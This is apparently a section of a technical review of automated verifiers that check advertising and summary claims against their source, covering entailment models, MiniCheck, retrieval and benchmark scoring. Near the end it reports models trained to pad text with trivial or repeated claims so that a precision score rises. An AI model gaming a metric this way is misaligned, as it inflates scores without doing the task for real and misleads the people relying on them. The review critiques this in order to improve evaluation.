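Early attempts to apply entailment models to whole documents worked badly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to the length of the input, since the models had been trained mostly on pairs of single sentences. In one example, a four-sentence document supported only the first two sentences of a three-sentence summary, but the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when given both texts whole. Laban and colleagues then scored every document sentence against every summary sentence and kept the best score for each summary sentence. The results were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with an average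 of 0.67. The separate scores are more useful than the average for checking claims, because the 0.04 shows which sentence to fix.

This method typically fails when a claim draws on more than one source sentence. Suppose the vacuum's sheet gave its two battery figures in separate sentences. Neither sentence alone would support the claim that the battery lasts more than three times as long in eco mode as at full power, but the two together would. Laban and colleagues found that results got worse when the pieces of source were smaller than the pieces of summary, and that blocks of two source sentences worked about as well as single ones. Keeping only the best score also lets one outlier decide the verdict, so their second version sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin.

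AlignScore, a later entailment model, compares each sentence with larger pieces of the source, each about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) showed in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that it still makes odd mistakes with names and numbers. When a source put the height of some mountains at about 2,000 ft, AlignScore gave "2,000 ft" 0.98 but "2000 ft" only 0.02. It also gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelt Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Wang and colleagues then trained a similar model on cleaner data, including examples with altered names and numbers, and it gave 0.86 to "2000 ft" and 0.44 to the misspelling. Specification sheets are full of numbers, so anyone using this kind of verifier should first put the numbers in one format.

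### Small models trained to check claims

*MiniCheck* is also small, but its developers trained it on claims that require several facts from several sentences. Given a document and a claim, it returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means the claim is counted as supported. Human-labelled examples of such multi-fact claims were scarce, so the developers used GPT-4 to produce training data in two ways.

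One method builds documents around existing claims. A model split each of about 400 human-written claims from Wikipedia into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a short news article containing all the sentences for a claim, and another that left out one sentence so that it wouldn't support the claim.

One claim was that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. According to the supporting article, the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and a renovation doubled its seating. Another version of the article leaves out the renovation, so it supports the number of migrants but not the stadium's capacity. The same claim appears in the training data as both supported and unsupported, so the model has to read the document and can't learn to rely on how plausible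 a claim sounds.

The other method starts from about 300 real news articles. The developers divided each into three parts of similar length, and GPT-4 summarised each part in a sentence. They then removed sentences from each part one at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also compared each summary with the other two parts of its article, which may support it less directly.

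The two methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples. The developers didn't formally measure how many were mislabeled. For the largest of the model's three versions, which has 770 million parameters, they added 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. Checking about 13,000 test claims with this version cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at 2024 prices. At the lower price, a company that produces thousands of variations of an advertisement could afford to check all of them.

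MiniCheck gives the same verdict to claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't address, and it gives no reasons for its verdicts. Splitting the text into claims helps locate errors, but MiniCheck's developers found that it didn't consistently improve accuracy. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents a model of about one billion parameters that writes a short rationale before giving each verdict. The paper also reports that MiniCheck does poorly on claims that take several steps to check.

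Small verifiers may also need retraining for new kinds of text. *PremiseCheck* (2026) checks statements in reviews of scientific papers against the papers themselves. When its developers replaced their usual verifier with a larger version of MiniCheck, the share of statements with a support score below 0.3 rose from 11.2% to 25.5%, excluding statements that the paper omits something. The whole system also became worse at finding errors. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained the same version of MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims, which improved its results on all three financial test sets. MiniCheck's training data did not include slogans or product sheets, so a company should test it on its own labelled examples before relying on it.

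### General language models

A general language model needs no special training. Given the source, the claim and a prompt, it can return any verdict the prompt specifies, along with a reason and the source line it used. MiniCheck's developers gave GPT-4 and other models a simple prompt, asking for a "yes" or "no" on whether the document substantiated all the information in the claim.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a more detailed prompt, under which the verifier should return "supported" only when the evidence establishes the whole claim, and "refuted" when a passage contradicts any important part of it. A measurement from another year isn't enough to refute a claim about this year. The prompt also labels the claim and the evidence as untrusted quotations, a sensible precaution if the text might contain something that looks like an instruction to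 the verifier.

General rules still don't specify what words mean for a particular product. If a walking stick is made of wood with a steel spike and a rubber tip, the verifier needs a rule for which of these counts as the base material. Satyadharma and colleagues therefore give the model separate instructions for each combination of product category and attribute. They estimated that writing these by hand for over 12,000 combinations would take more than 3,000 working days. Instead, a model writes them from a few human examples and the catalogue's definitions, which cut the human effort per attribute from 5.1 hours to 3 minutes. An advertiser with a single range of products could write the few instructions it needs by hand.

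Checking several claims in one call lowers the cost. The MiniCheck paper tested this by giving GPT-4 a document and all the sentences of its summary at once. The results were about as good as with one call per sentence, and the cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72. This approach suits advertisements because all the claims in one usually share a short source.

A common error is for the model to fill a gap in the source with outside information or a plausible guess. TRACE guards against this by requiring a word-for-word quotation for every proposed value. When similar models write and check the text, they may make the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this risk in TRACE, where both models came from the Gemini family.

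Using several models to check a claim helps less than their number suggests. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked product attributes with a panel of 21 verifiers, using seven models with three prompts each. The verifiers' mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt wording, so a second opinion should come from a different model family.

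### Claims that need a table lookup or arithmetic

Some claims follow from the source's numbers but aren't stated in it, so a verifier that looks for a matching sentence won't find one. For example, the vacuum's sheet never states that eco mode runs more than three times as long as full power, but it supports the claim because 40 divided by 12 is about 3.3.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SciLens*, built a system for such claims in scientific papers. It takes a claim with one table or figure and, for tables, makes three model calls:

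1. **Split:** the model separates the central facts, such as values, comparisons and rankings, from background such as explanations.
2. **Locate:** it ties each central fact to a row, a column heading, a cell value and a unit. If the claim involves a ratio, a difference or an average, it also records the calculation.
3. **Decide:** the claim counts as supported only if the table entails every central fact.

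SciLens treats exact numbers and words such as "all", "only" and "highest" strictly, since one counterexample makes the claim false. Looser words such as "around" or "slightly" pass if the table shows the same direction and roughly the same size. These rules also work well for advertising, where "our lightest model" needs a comparison with every other model, and "around 40 minutes" doesn't need a figure of exactly 40.

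SciLens's approach to background claims works less well for persuasive text. It accepts an explanation without support as long as the evidence doesn't contradict it, because a table can show that a method ranked first without showing why. Under this rule, the patented motor in "40 minutes in eco mode, thanks to our patented motor" could count as background and need no support. In persuasive text, explanations should be treated as central claims because they often persuade the buyer.

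SciLens also has trouble with errors like the vacuum's. In tests on altered tables, it improved most over a single plain prompt on tables with a changed value, and less on those with swapped rows or columns. The battery claim is closer to a swap, because it attaches a real value from the sheet, 40 minutes, to the wrong mode. The method also uses a lot of compute for what it does. The larger of its two models generated about 26,500 tokens per table claim, and the smaller one about twice as many. It seems reasonable to keep it for claims that involve a calculation or a large table, and to send simple ones to a verifier that uses less compute.

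### Finding the right passage in a long source

A 200-page manual or a candidate's full voting record may be too long to fit in a prompt, in which case the checker first has to retrieve the relevant passages. A common method turns the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the verifier the passages closest in meaning to the claim. If the search misses the passage that supports a claim, the verifier correctly finds no support in the passages it received and returns "not in the source", even though the source does support the claim.

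A search can miss the evidence for a claim when the source uses different words, as when a claim that a vacuum is quiet depends on a line about decibels. It can also miss evidence that is scattered across the source. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One passage might mention one purchase, another the second, and a third the healthcare strategy. A search that returns only two of the three would make a supported claim look unsupported.

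VeriTrail numbers every source sentence and asks a model for the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply the claim is true or false. It discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence. When it reaches the original source, it gives the verifier the whole passage around each chosen sentence, because a line such as "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" doesn't identify the person or the company. If the model selects no sentences, the claim automatically counts as "not fully supported".

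VeriTrail can keep searching after a negative verdict, in case it missed a supporting passage. Metropolitansky and Larson designed it for texts that a model writes in stages, such as a book summary built from chapter summaries. It starts with the last stage and works back towards the original book. After a negative verdict, it searches the material behind everything it has just searched, including the parts where it found nothing. On book summaries, stopping after three negative verdicts in a row instead of after the first cut the share of supported claims it wrongly flagged from 17.2% to 3.6%, but also cut the share of unsupported claims it caught from 86.5% to 70.8%. Searching further gives the verifier more chances to find real support, but also to mistake other passages for support.

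Putting the whole source into the prompt avoids retrieval, but the model may still use it poorly. When given entire books in the same tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini each accepted more than two thirds of the unsupported claims. Newer models may do better.

A "not in the source" verdict is harder to check than a "supported" one, because it has no passage to look up and depends on the search having missed nothing. When the source is long, it makes sense to repeat the search in different words before accepting this verdict, particularly if the company believes the claim is true.

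### Why contradiction and silence need separate verdicts

A claim that the source contradicts needs correcting, but one that the source doesn't mention may be true, and the company may only need to find the evidence.

TRACE's auditor keeps these cases apart by working through its questions in a fixed order:

1. If the first model gave no value, was that reasonable? If so, the auditor passes it. If the evidence clearly contains a value, it fails it.
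2. Do the catalogue, the supplier records or the images directly settle the value? If they support it, it passes. If they contradict it, it fails. In either case, the auditor doesn't search the web.
3. If the value came from the web and the other evidence is silent, what does a new search find? Confirmation for the exact product is a pass and a contradiction is a fail. If the search finds only similar variants, generic pages or nothing relevant, the value is "unverified".
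4. If the first model cited the catalogue, a supplier record or an image that doesn't support the value, the value fails, and the auditor doesn't look for web evidence to rescue it.
5. If sources about the exact product conflict, the value is "uncertain" and goes to a person.

An early version of the auditor had only two verdicts, "pass" and "fail". Kumar and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers on grocery and alcohol products. In 87.8% of the disagreements, the auditor had rejected a value that the reviewers considered correct. The "fail" label covered both real contradictions and values that the auditor couldn't confirm, so the researchers split that label and left the standard for a pass unchanged.

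A faithfulness check can follow this order but should leave out the web search. TRACE checks whether a value is true of the product, so it makes sense to look further when the catalogue has no information about it. For an advertisement written from a product sheet, the verdict on a claim is already "not in the source" if the sheet has no information about it. Searching further would test factual accuracy, and the checker should record that result separately.

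What to do about each verdict is a separate decision. DoorDash automatically publishes unverified values if the first model's confidence was high enough, reasoning that they are plausible and nothing contradicts them. An advertiser might prefer to block contradicted claims and hold back those missing from the source until the product team finds evidence.

Verifiers sometimes choose the wrong verdict even when the verdicts are kept separate. In 27.5% of its errors, the SynthAVE panel answered "unknown" when the text contradicted the value. Scarinci and colleagues consider this caution preferable in a catalogue. It is less suitable in advertising, because a false claim could be grouped with merely undocumented ones and seem less urgent. Claims with a number or a named feature deserve a second look before anyone treats them as harmless additions.

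### Verdicts for the vacuum advertisement

With the sheet as the only source, each claim in the vacuum advertisement gets the following verdict.

| Claim | Deciding line in the sheet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The vacuum runs for up to 40 minutes at full power | Battery life: 12 minutes at full power | **Contradicted** |
| The vacuum is compatible with a HEPA filter | Compatible with a HEPA filter, sold separately | **Supported** |
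| The vacuum is quieter than [the maker's earlier models] | None: the sheet gives 72 dB for this model but no figure for earlier ones | **Not in the source** |
| Thousands of people have chosen the vacuum | None: the sheet has no sales or customer figures | **Not in the source** |

"The clean your family deserves" gets no verdict because the selection step set it aside as puffery.

Two lines of the sheet are relevant to the battery claim. "40 minutes in eco mode" has the same number as the claim, and "12 minutes at full power" has the same condition. The second line decides the verdict because it gives a different time for the same condition. A verifier that keeps only the highest entailment score could approve the claim based on the first line, because it doesn't check whether another line contradicts the claim. Requiring the verifier to quote the line it relied on would make this mistake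 easy to spot.

"HEPA-ready" passes because the claim is only that the vacuum works with a HEPA filter, and the sheet confirms it. The words "sold separately" don't change the verdict because the advertisement doesn't literally say that a filter is in the box.

The verdict on "Quieter than ever" could change if the company added the sheets for its earlier models to the source. They would have to cover every earlier model, because one quieter predecessor would contradict the claim. The noise figures would also have to come from the same kind of test, since a reading of 72 dB at full power can't be compared with one taken in eco mode or from further away.

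## How often automated verifiers are right

The best verifiers of late 2026 score about 80% on the main public test, where guessing scores 50%. They still pass about one in seven to one in three of the claims that people marked as unsupported, depending on the verifier and the sample. Some of the measured error comes from errors in the test labels. The tests use summaries, answers and encyclopaedia text, so they are only an indirect guide to how a verifier will handle an advertisement.

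### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

To test a verifier, researchers pair claims with documents, have people label each claim as supported or unsupported, and compare the verifier's verdicts with those labels. One widely used collection is LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that accompanies MiniCheck. It has grown since its release, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. More than half come from RAGTruth, a late addition.

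Plain accuracy is a poor measure when one label dominates. In the dataset of CNN news summaries, 501 claims are supported and 57 are not. A verifier that passed everything would be right 89.8% of the time and catch no errors at all. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving the two labels equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims passed ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims)

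A verifier that passes every claim has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the average of 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones. LLM-AggreFact's headline score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy across its 11 datasets, so a dataset of 358 claims counts as much as RAGTruth, which has 16,371.

Macro F1 starts from two other quantities. For unsupported claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags. F1 combines them:

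F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages this score for unsupported claims with the same score for supported ones. On the CNN summaries, the verifier that passes everything gets 0% and 94.6%, so its macro F1 is 47.3%. Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 depends on how common unsupported claims are, because precision drops when there are few real errors. Scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different proportions of unsupported claims.

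Which verifier scores higher can depend on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text, on the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Astra scored higher on balanced accuracy (73.8% to 73.3%), and Jev scored higher on macro F1 (79.1% to 78.2%). Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. That difference would matter most to an advertiser, but neither measure shows it.

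A verifier can err by passing an unsupported claim (a miss) or by flagging a supported one (a false alarm). In advertising, a miss may put a false statement in front of buyers, while a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time, so it makes sense to ask for both rates and not just the average.

### Errors and ambiguity in the labels

A verifier's score also depends on the quality of the benchmark's labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks: the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer (claims that require several Wikipedia articles to check), and CoverBench (tables and other complex formats).

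Four language models first judged every example. In 40% of cases, at least one of them disagreed with the human label. Three more model-based judges then checked the reasoning behind the disputed verdicts, one for completeness, one for logic and one for whether each step was justified. Two human annotators reviewed each of the 344 examples that satisfied all three judges, taking about four minutes per example. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In the other 68, about a fifth of the 344, the model was wrong.

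Seo and colleagues sorted nearly all the ambiguous cases into four kinds:

- **Contextual (37.7%):** the document is incomplete or indirect. A claim may give someone's full name, for instance, when the document gives only part of it.
- **Linguistic (29.6%):** the wording has more than one reading or is too vague to settle.
- **Knowledge (20.1%):** the verdict depends on something the document doesn't state, such as that H₂O is water.
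- **Numerical (10.1%):** the verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable, as with "1000" for 1000.3.

They then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous cases and scored the verifiers again. The table gives macro F1 for five of the nine verifiers they ranked.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 86.0% | 1st, unchanged |
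| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4% | 81.2% | 2nd to 5th |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7% | 85.4% | 3rd to 2nd |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8% | 82.9% | 4th to 3rd |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 67.2% | 9th, unchanged |

Some of this rise came from the method. Seo and colleagues rechecked only labels that a model had disagreed with, so their corrections tended to move the labels towards the models' verdicts. They excluded the four models used for this step from the ranking, but the other general models may judge claims in similar ways, which could put MiniCheck at a disadvantage. The study is good evidence that label errors can change a ranking, but the exact scores after cleaning deserve less weight.

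These models are old, but another result is probably still useful. Putting nine worked examples in the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general models. On the cleaned data, o1 rose from 85.4% to 88.7% and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2% to 73.9%. Seo and colleagues also tried four other sets of nine examples on four models, and these worked about as well. They suspect that the task has too many edge cases for instructions alone to cover.

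Examples about the same source seem to help even more. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each of 75 articles and consists of cases on which earlier verifiers had often disagreed. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of at most 68.8% with ordinary prompts, and 84.0% when it also saw the other nine summaries of the same article with the errors that people had marked in them. An advertiser that generates dozens of variations from one product sheet could have people mark the errors in the first few, then include those in the verifier's prompt.

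### The statements removed before testing

Before looking for label errors, Seo and colleagues had a model read each statement without its document and removed those it considered ambiguous or unverifiable. These made up about 42% of the statements and included opinions and lines like "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. They removed another 3% because the wording nearly copied the document.

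The filter removed 6 of 100 sampled statements from a dataset of reasoning steps and 85 of 100 from RAGTruth. The researchers made it strict because they wanted to keep only clearly verifiable statements, so the 42% figure overstates how many were uncheckable.

Scores on the cleaned data apply only to advertising claims that are already clear and complete. "Quieter than ever" would probably be filtered out. Someone checking an advertisement first has to select, split and rewrite the raw copy into clear claims, and any mistakes in those steps add to the verifier's own.

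### Where verifiers stand in 2026

According to Hobbs and Hinson, the six best published systems on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard scored between 77.8% and 79.5% on 15 November 2026. All six are decision models like Jev. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, queries two decision models about each claim. It also queries a general frontier model unless both decision models rate the claim as supported with high confidence. GauntletScore scored 79.5% (95% interval 78.5% to 80.5%), level with the best of the six. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and keep its code closed, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score.

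Progress on this benchmark has been slow. *ThinknCheck* reports scores of 75.3% for GPT-4, 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and 78.1% for its own 1-billion-parameter model.

Verifiers with similar averages can behave very differently. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with its three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims, but they don't name the models.

| Verifier | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
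|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The decision models miss about a third of unsupported claims, and the frontier model misses about a fifth but raises nearly twice as many false alarms. GauntletScore falls between them because it counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. An advertiser who mainly wants to avoid missing unsupported claims might prefer the frontier model alone.

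GPT-6 Astra scored lower than these figures, at 73.8%, in Do Rosario and Atef's test, which used a small sample from the benchmark's development set. Jev also scored lower on that sample, with 73.3% compared with 78.7% on the leaderboard. Raising Astra's reasoning effort increased its score only to 74.1% and cut its misses from 14.1% to 13.1%. However, the prompt told it to give no reasoning in its answer, and at the lower setting it usually did no hidden reasoning either. The test therefore doesn't show how well Astra would do with a prompt that encourages it to reason through the claim.

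Bad labels may explain part of the plateau. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, the six leading systems score only 59.0% to 60.6%. After Seo and colleagues filtered and relabelled the ExpertQA claims, o1 reached a macro F1 of 83.8% on those that remained. The measure and the selection of claims differ, but a gap this wide suggests that unclear claims and disputed labels cause much of the difficulty. Some later work, such as *FaithLens* (2025), has switched to the cleaned version. The public labels may also inflate scores, because any of these models may have been trained on them.

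*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriGray, a successor to FaithBench. It keeps many of FaithBench's documents, adds summaries by newer models and relabels everything, for a total of 2,044 sentences. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and caught 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences, while MiniCheck caught 25.7%. GPT-5 may have had a slight advantage, since it was one of five models whose disagreements the annotators used to decide which labels to recheck.

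Judging a whole answer at once is harder. For the document task in the FACTS benchmark, Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 answers, where one unsupported claim was enough to fail an answer. The two they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, had macro F1 scores of about 65%. The published figures imply that Gemini caught 33 of the 68 unfaithful answers and GPT-5 caught 46. These two judges produced the scores for o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus given in the first section. A gap of 26 points is probably too large to be explained by errors of this size, but a gap of two or three might not be.

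Splitting a text into claims doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, MiniCheck averaged 73.5% over four datasets when it checked whole summaries and 71.2% when it checked claims separately, although checking claims separately worked better on FaithBench. On the CNN summaries, which are often correct apart from one detail, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported cases and decision model A caught 21. About half of the cases that only GauntletScore got right were due to reading the summary one sentence at a time.

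### How much people disagree

People checking the same statement sometimes disagree, so no verifier can agree with all of them. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, measured how often clinicians agreed with one another and with an automated verifier on medical notes. The VeriFact system splits a summary of a hospital stay into statements, retrieves relevant facts from the patient's records and has a model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge each statement. To test it, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement as "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed". The final label was decided by majority vote, with further review of unresolved cases.

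For summaries written by a model, the results were as follows.

| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

VeriFact seems to do about as well as a clinician on this kind of text. Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggest that it checks facts better than the average clinician, but these figures are for different units, and the two rates are almost equal for single claims. VeriFact was also compared with labels decided by majority vote, while clinicians were compared with each other. A majority vote removes some individual errors, so a typical clinician would probably agree with the final labels more often than with a single colleague.

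Most of the agreement came from easy cases. Among single claims in model-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement fell to 34.0%. Selecting disputed claims lowers the figure by itself, but the result is still striking because it is about what two-to-one splits would produce. This suggests that the clinicians seldom all rejected the same claim for the same reason.

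VeriFact had trouble with the same distinction. It tended to label claims "not supported" when clinicians chose "not addressed", and merging the two labels raised its agreement with them on human-written summaries by 10 to 15 points. Verdicts that separate contradiction from silence are useful for the reasons given in the previous section, but they are also the least reliable.

More recent comparisons with people vary widely. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 checked answers about places against a written brief. It agreed with a human annotator on 85.0% of labels, or 0.685 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest group of disagreements concerned generic statements such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", a kind of statement also common in advertisements. The annotator accepted these as inferences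 from the brief, but Claude treated them as outside knowledge.

An automated verifier's average score can match the human average even when its individual verdicts don't. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot for students, GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 2 how well answers kept to their source. Its average was 1.67 and the human average was 1.63, but agreement on individual answers was only 0.40. A company could perhaps use such a verifier to compare two copywriting models, but not to decide which lines to delete.

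*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, found that an automated judge agreed with people more often when it had a written guide for each question on what counts as grounded. The guide helped most, human-labelled examples and a better prompt also helped, and web search made little difference. The final judge agreed with people 4.2 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another.

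### Where verifiers tend to go wrong

**Outside knowledge.** A verifier should judge only from the source, but a language model knows a great deal that the source leaves out. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions the green jackets of the golfer Jack Nicklaus, and a summary that turns them into Masters Tournament wins. That is correct, but only a reader who knows golf can tell. They define such a sentence s by two conditions, where D is the document and E is knowledge of the world:

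D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.

About 9% of the sentences in VeriGray were of this kind, and the models tested mostly classed them as faithful. GPT-4o answered "supported" in 90.6% of the cases that Seo and colleagues labelled as knowledge ambiguity, but in only 65.6% when the prompt included nine worked examples. There were only about 32 such cases, and either verdict was arguable, but the shift shows that a prompt can change how much outside knowledge a model uses.

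Automated verifiers are likely to pass unsupported claims most often when the product is famous, since a model may have learned in training that a phone is waterproof and pass the claim even though the product sheet doesn't mention it. One way to test for this is to change a few figures in a copy of the sheet and see whether the verdicts change.

**Fluent text.** Polished writing can make a false claim look checked. Hobbs and Hinson admit sending out a model-drafted message that credited a lawyer with a court decision he had only written about. Nobody checked it because it read naturally. It is less clear whether automated verifiers are lenient for the same reason. Some are lenient in general, like the two decision models above. Others are strict. In *EJAI* (2026), which tested a system that answers questions about data centres, GPT-6 Astra was a harsher judge than GPT-4o. The benchmarks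 described here don't isolate the effect of fluency, which would require comparing verdicts on the same false claim in polished and clumsy wording.

Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own text, and use judges from two companies to reduce the effect. Their results don't show whether this was enough. The four highest scores on the document task went to three Gemini models and GPT-5, which come from the same two companies as the judges. But GPT-5.1 and o3, which also come from one of those companies, scored well below Claude, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation. VeriFact used a single model to write the summaries, split them and judge them, and still agreed closely with the clinicians. But nobody compared that model with a judge from another family, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

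Small verifiers do noticeably worse on claims that take several steps to check, such as combining facts or reading a table. On CoverBench, MiniCheck scored 59.3% and o1, given worked examples, scored 75.1%. On HoVer, the scores were 74.9% and 85.3%. Seo and colleagues narrowed this gap by generating more training data. They had a model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it and answer that question from another article, then repeat these steps to build claims that needed several documents. To make unsupported versions, they removed some of the documents or altered a detail. Adding 25,200 of these examples to a small model's training data raised its score from 58.5% to 66.0% on CoverBench and from 75.6% to 81.0% on HoVer.

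Most of the 68 clear model errors in their review were more mundane: 47.1% came from overlooking a detail of the claim and 36.8% from misreading the evidence, while only 7.3% were numerical. A verifier could easily make the most common error with the vacuum's "40 minutes at full power" by overlooking "at full power".

### From news and medical notes to persuasive text

Part of RAGTruth resembles an advertiser's task, because it contains overviews that models wrote from structured data. The six leading verifiers do well on RAGTruth as a whole, scoring between 87.0% and 90.5%. Short sources may also help slightly, since GauntletScore scored 81.0% on sources of fewer than 200 words and 77.4% on sources of 800 or more.

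Only 8% of RAGTruth's claims are unsupported, whereas 77.1% of the Japanese search advertisements that Kato and colleagues studied contained something their landing page didn't support. The first figure counts claims and the second counts whole texts, but they suggest that unsupported material is far more common in advertising. If a verifier missed the same proportion of unsupported claims in both settings, a larger share of the claims it passed in advertising would be unsupported.

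The doctor-written summaries in the VeriFact study are a closer parallel to advertising, because the doctors knew things that weren't in the records the checkers saw, much as a copywriter may know things that aren't in the product sheet. On single claims from these summaries, agreement between clinicians fell from 88.5% to 73.3%. When VeriFact only had to decide whether a claim was supported, it agreed with the final labels 79.2% of the time. Rates in this range seem more realistic for advertising than the 92.7% in the study's abstract, and slogans could lower them.

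Simple number checks can also be unreliable. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the figures in a claim with those in its source. In the LLM-AggreFact test, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. It might do better on product sheets, where figures have fixed units and labels, but a company should test that before relying on it.

Tests on persuasive text itself would be better evidence. Kato and colleagues had people label advertisements that could be used for such a test, at least for Japanese search advertising. In a large UK study of political persuasion, researchers compared their automated fact-checker with human judgements. A company can also build its own test from copy it has already generated, with two people labelling each claim independently. The test needs plenty of unsupported claims, because their number determines how precisely it measures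 the verifier's miss rate. The CNN summaries contained only 57, so the 95% interval for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

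## Turning verdicts into a score and allowing for error

### The share of supported claims

The simplest score divides the supported claims by all the claims in the text:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

In the vacuum advertisement, the sheet supports one claim out of four, so the text's precision is 25%. (This is different from the precision of a verifier's flags, discussed in the previous section.) The formula treats contradicted claims and claims missing from the source alike, so it helps to also report the share of contradicted claims, as Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) do in *Beyond Precision*.

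An advertisement can score well if it makes few claims, like the answer about wind energy in the first section. If the copywriter deletes everything except "HEPA-ready", the precision rises to 100%. Padding can also raise precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography could earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained models to pad biographies with either obvious statements or repetition, and both methods raised the precision of Mistral 7B well above that of its normal writing. GPT-2, a 2019 model that has very little information about most people, reached 82.2% with obvious statements.

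| Biographies | Precision | Precision after removing padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal writing | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |

A model trained to raise its precision could end up writing copy like this, even though no advertiser would ask for it. Verifiers that score a whole text at once have a related weakness. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) shows that adding phrases with no factual content can raise a summary's score.

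### Rewarding coverage and removing padding

One remedy is to set a target for the amount of correct content. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted a measure called F1 at K from SAFE, one of the splitters compared with Claimify earlier. K is the number of supported claims that a complete text should contain. If a text makes C claims and the source supports S of them, then:

P = S ÷ C

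R = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

Here P is precision and R is recall, and F1 at K combines them with the formula from the previous section. Suppose K is 8 for a product page. A page with two claims, both supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, so its F1 is 40%. A page with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 89%. The second page scores higher despite its two unsupported claims. That may be reasonable for answers to questions, where missing information is a fault. But an advertiser can be liable for each false claim, so it should look at precision and recall separately.

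The choice of K is also debatable. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, so adding a few wordy models would raise K and lower the recall of the others. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. Other work still uses the measure, such as *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses GPT-5 to check the claims.

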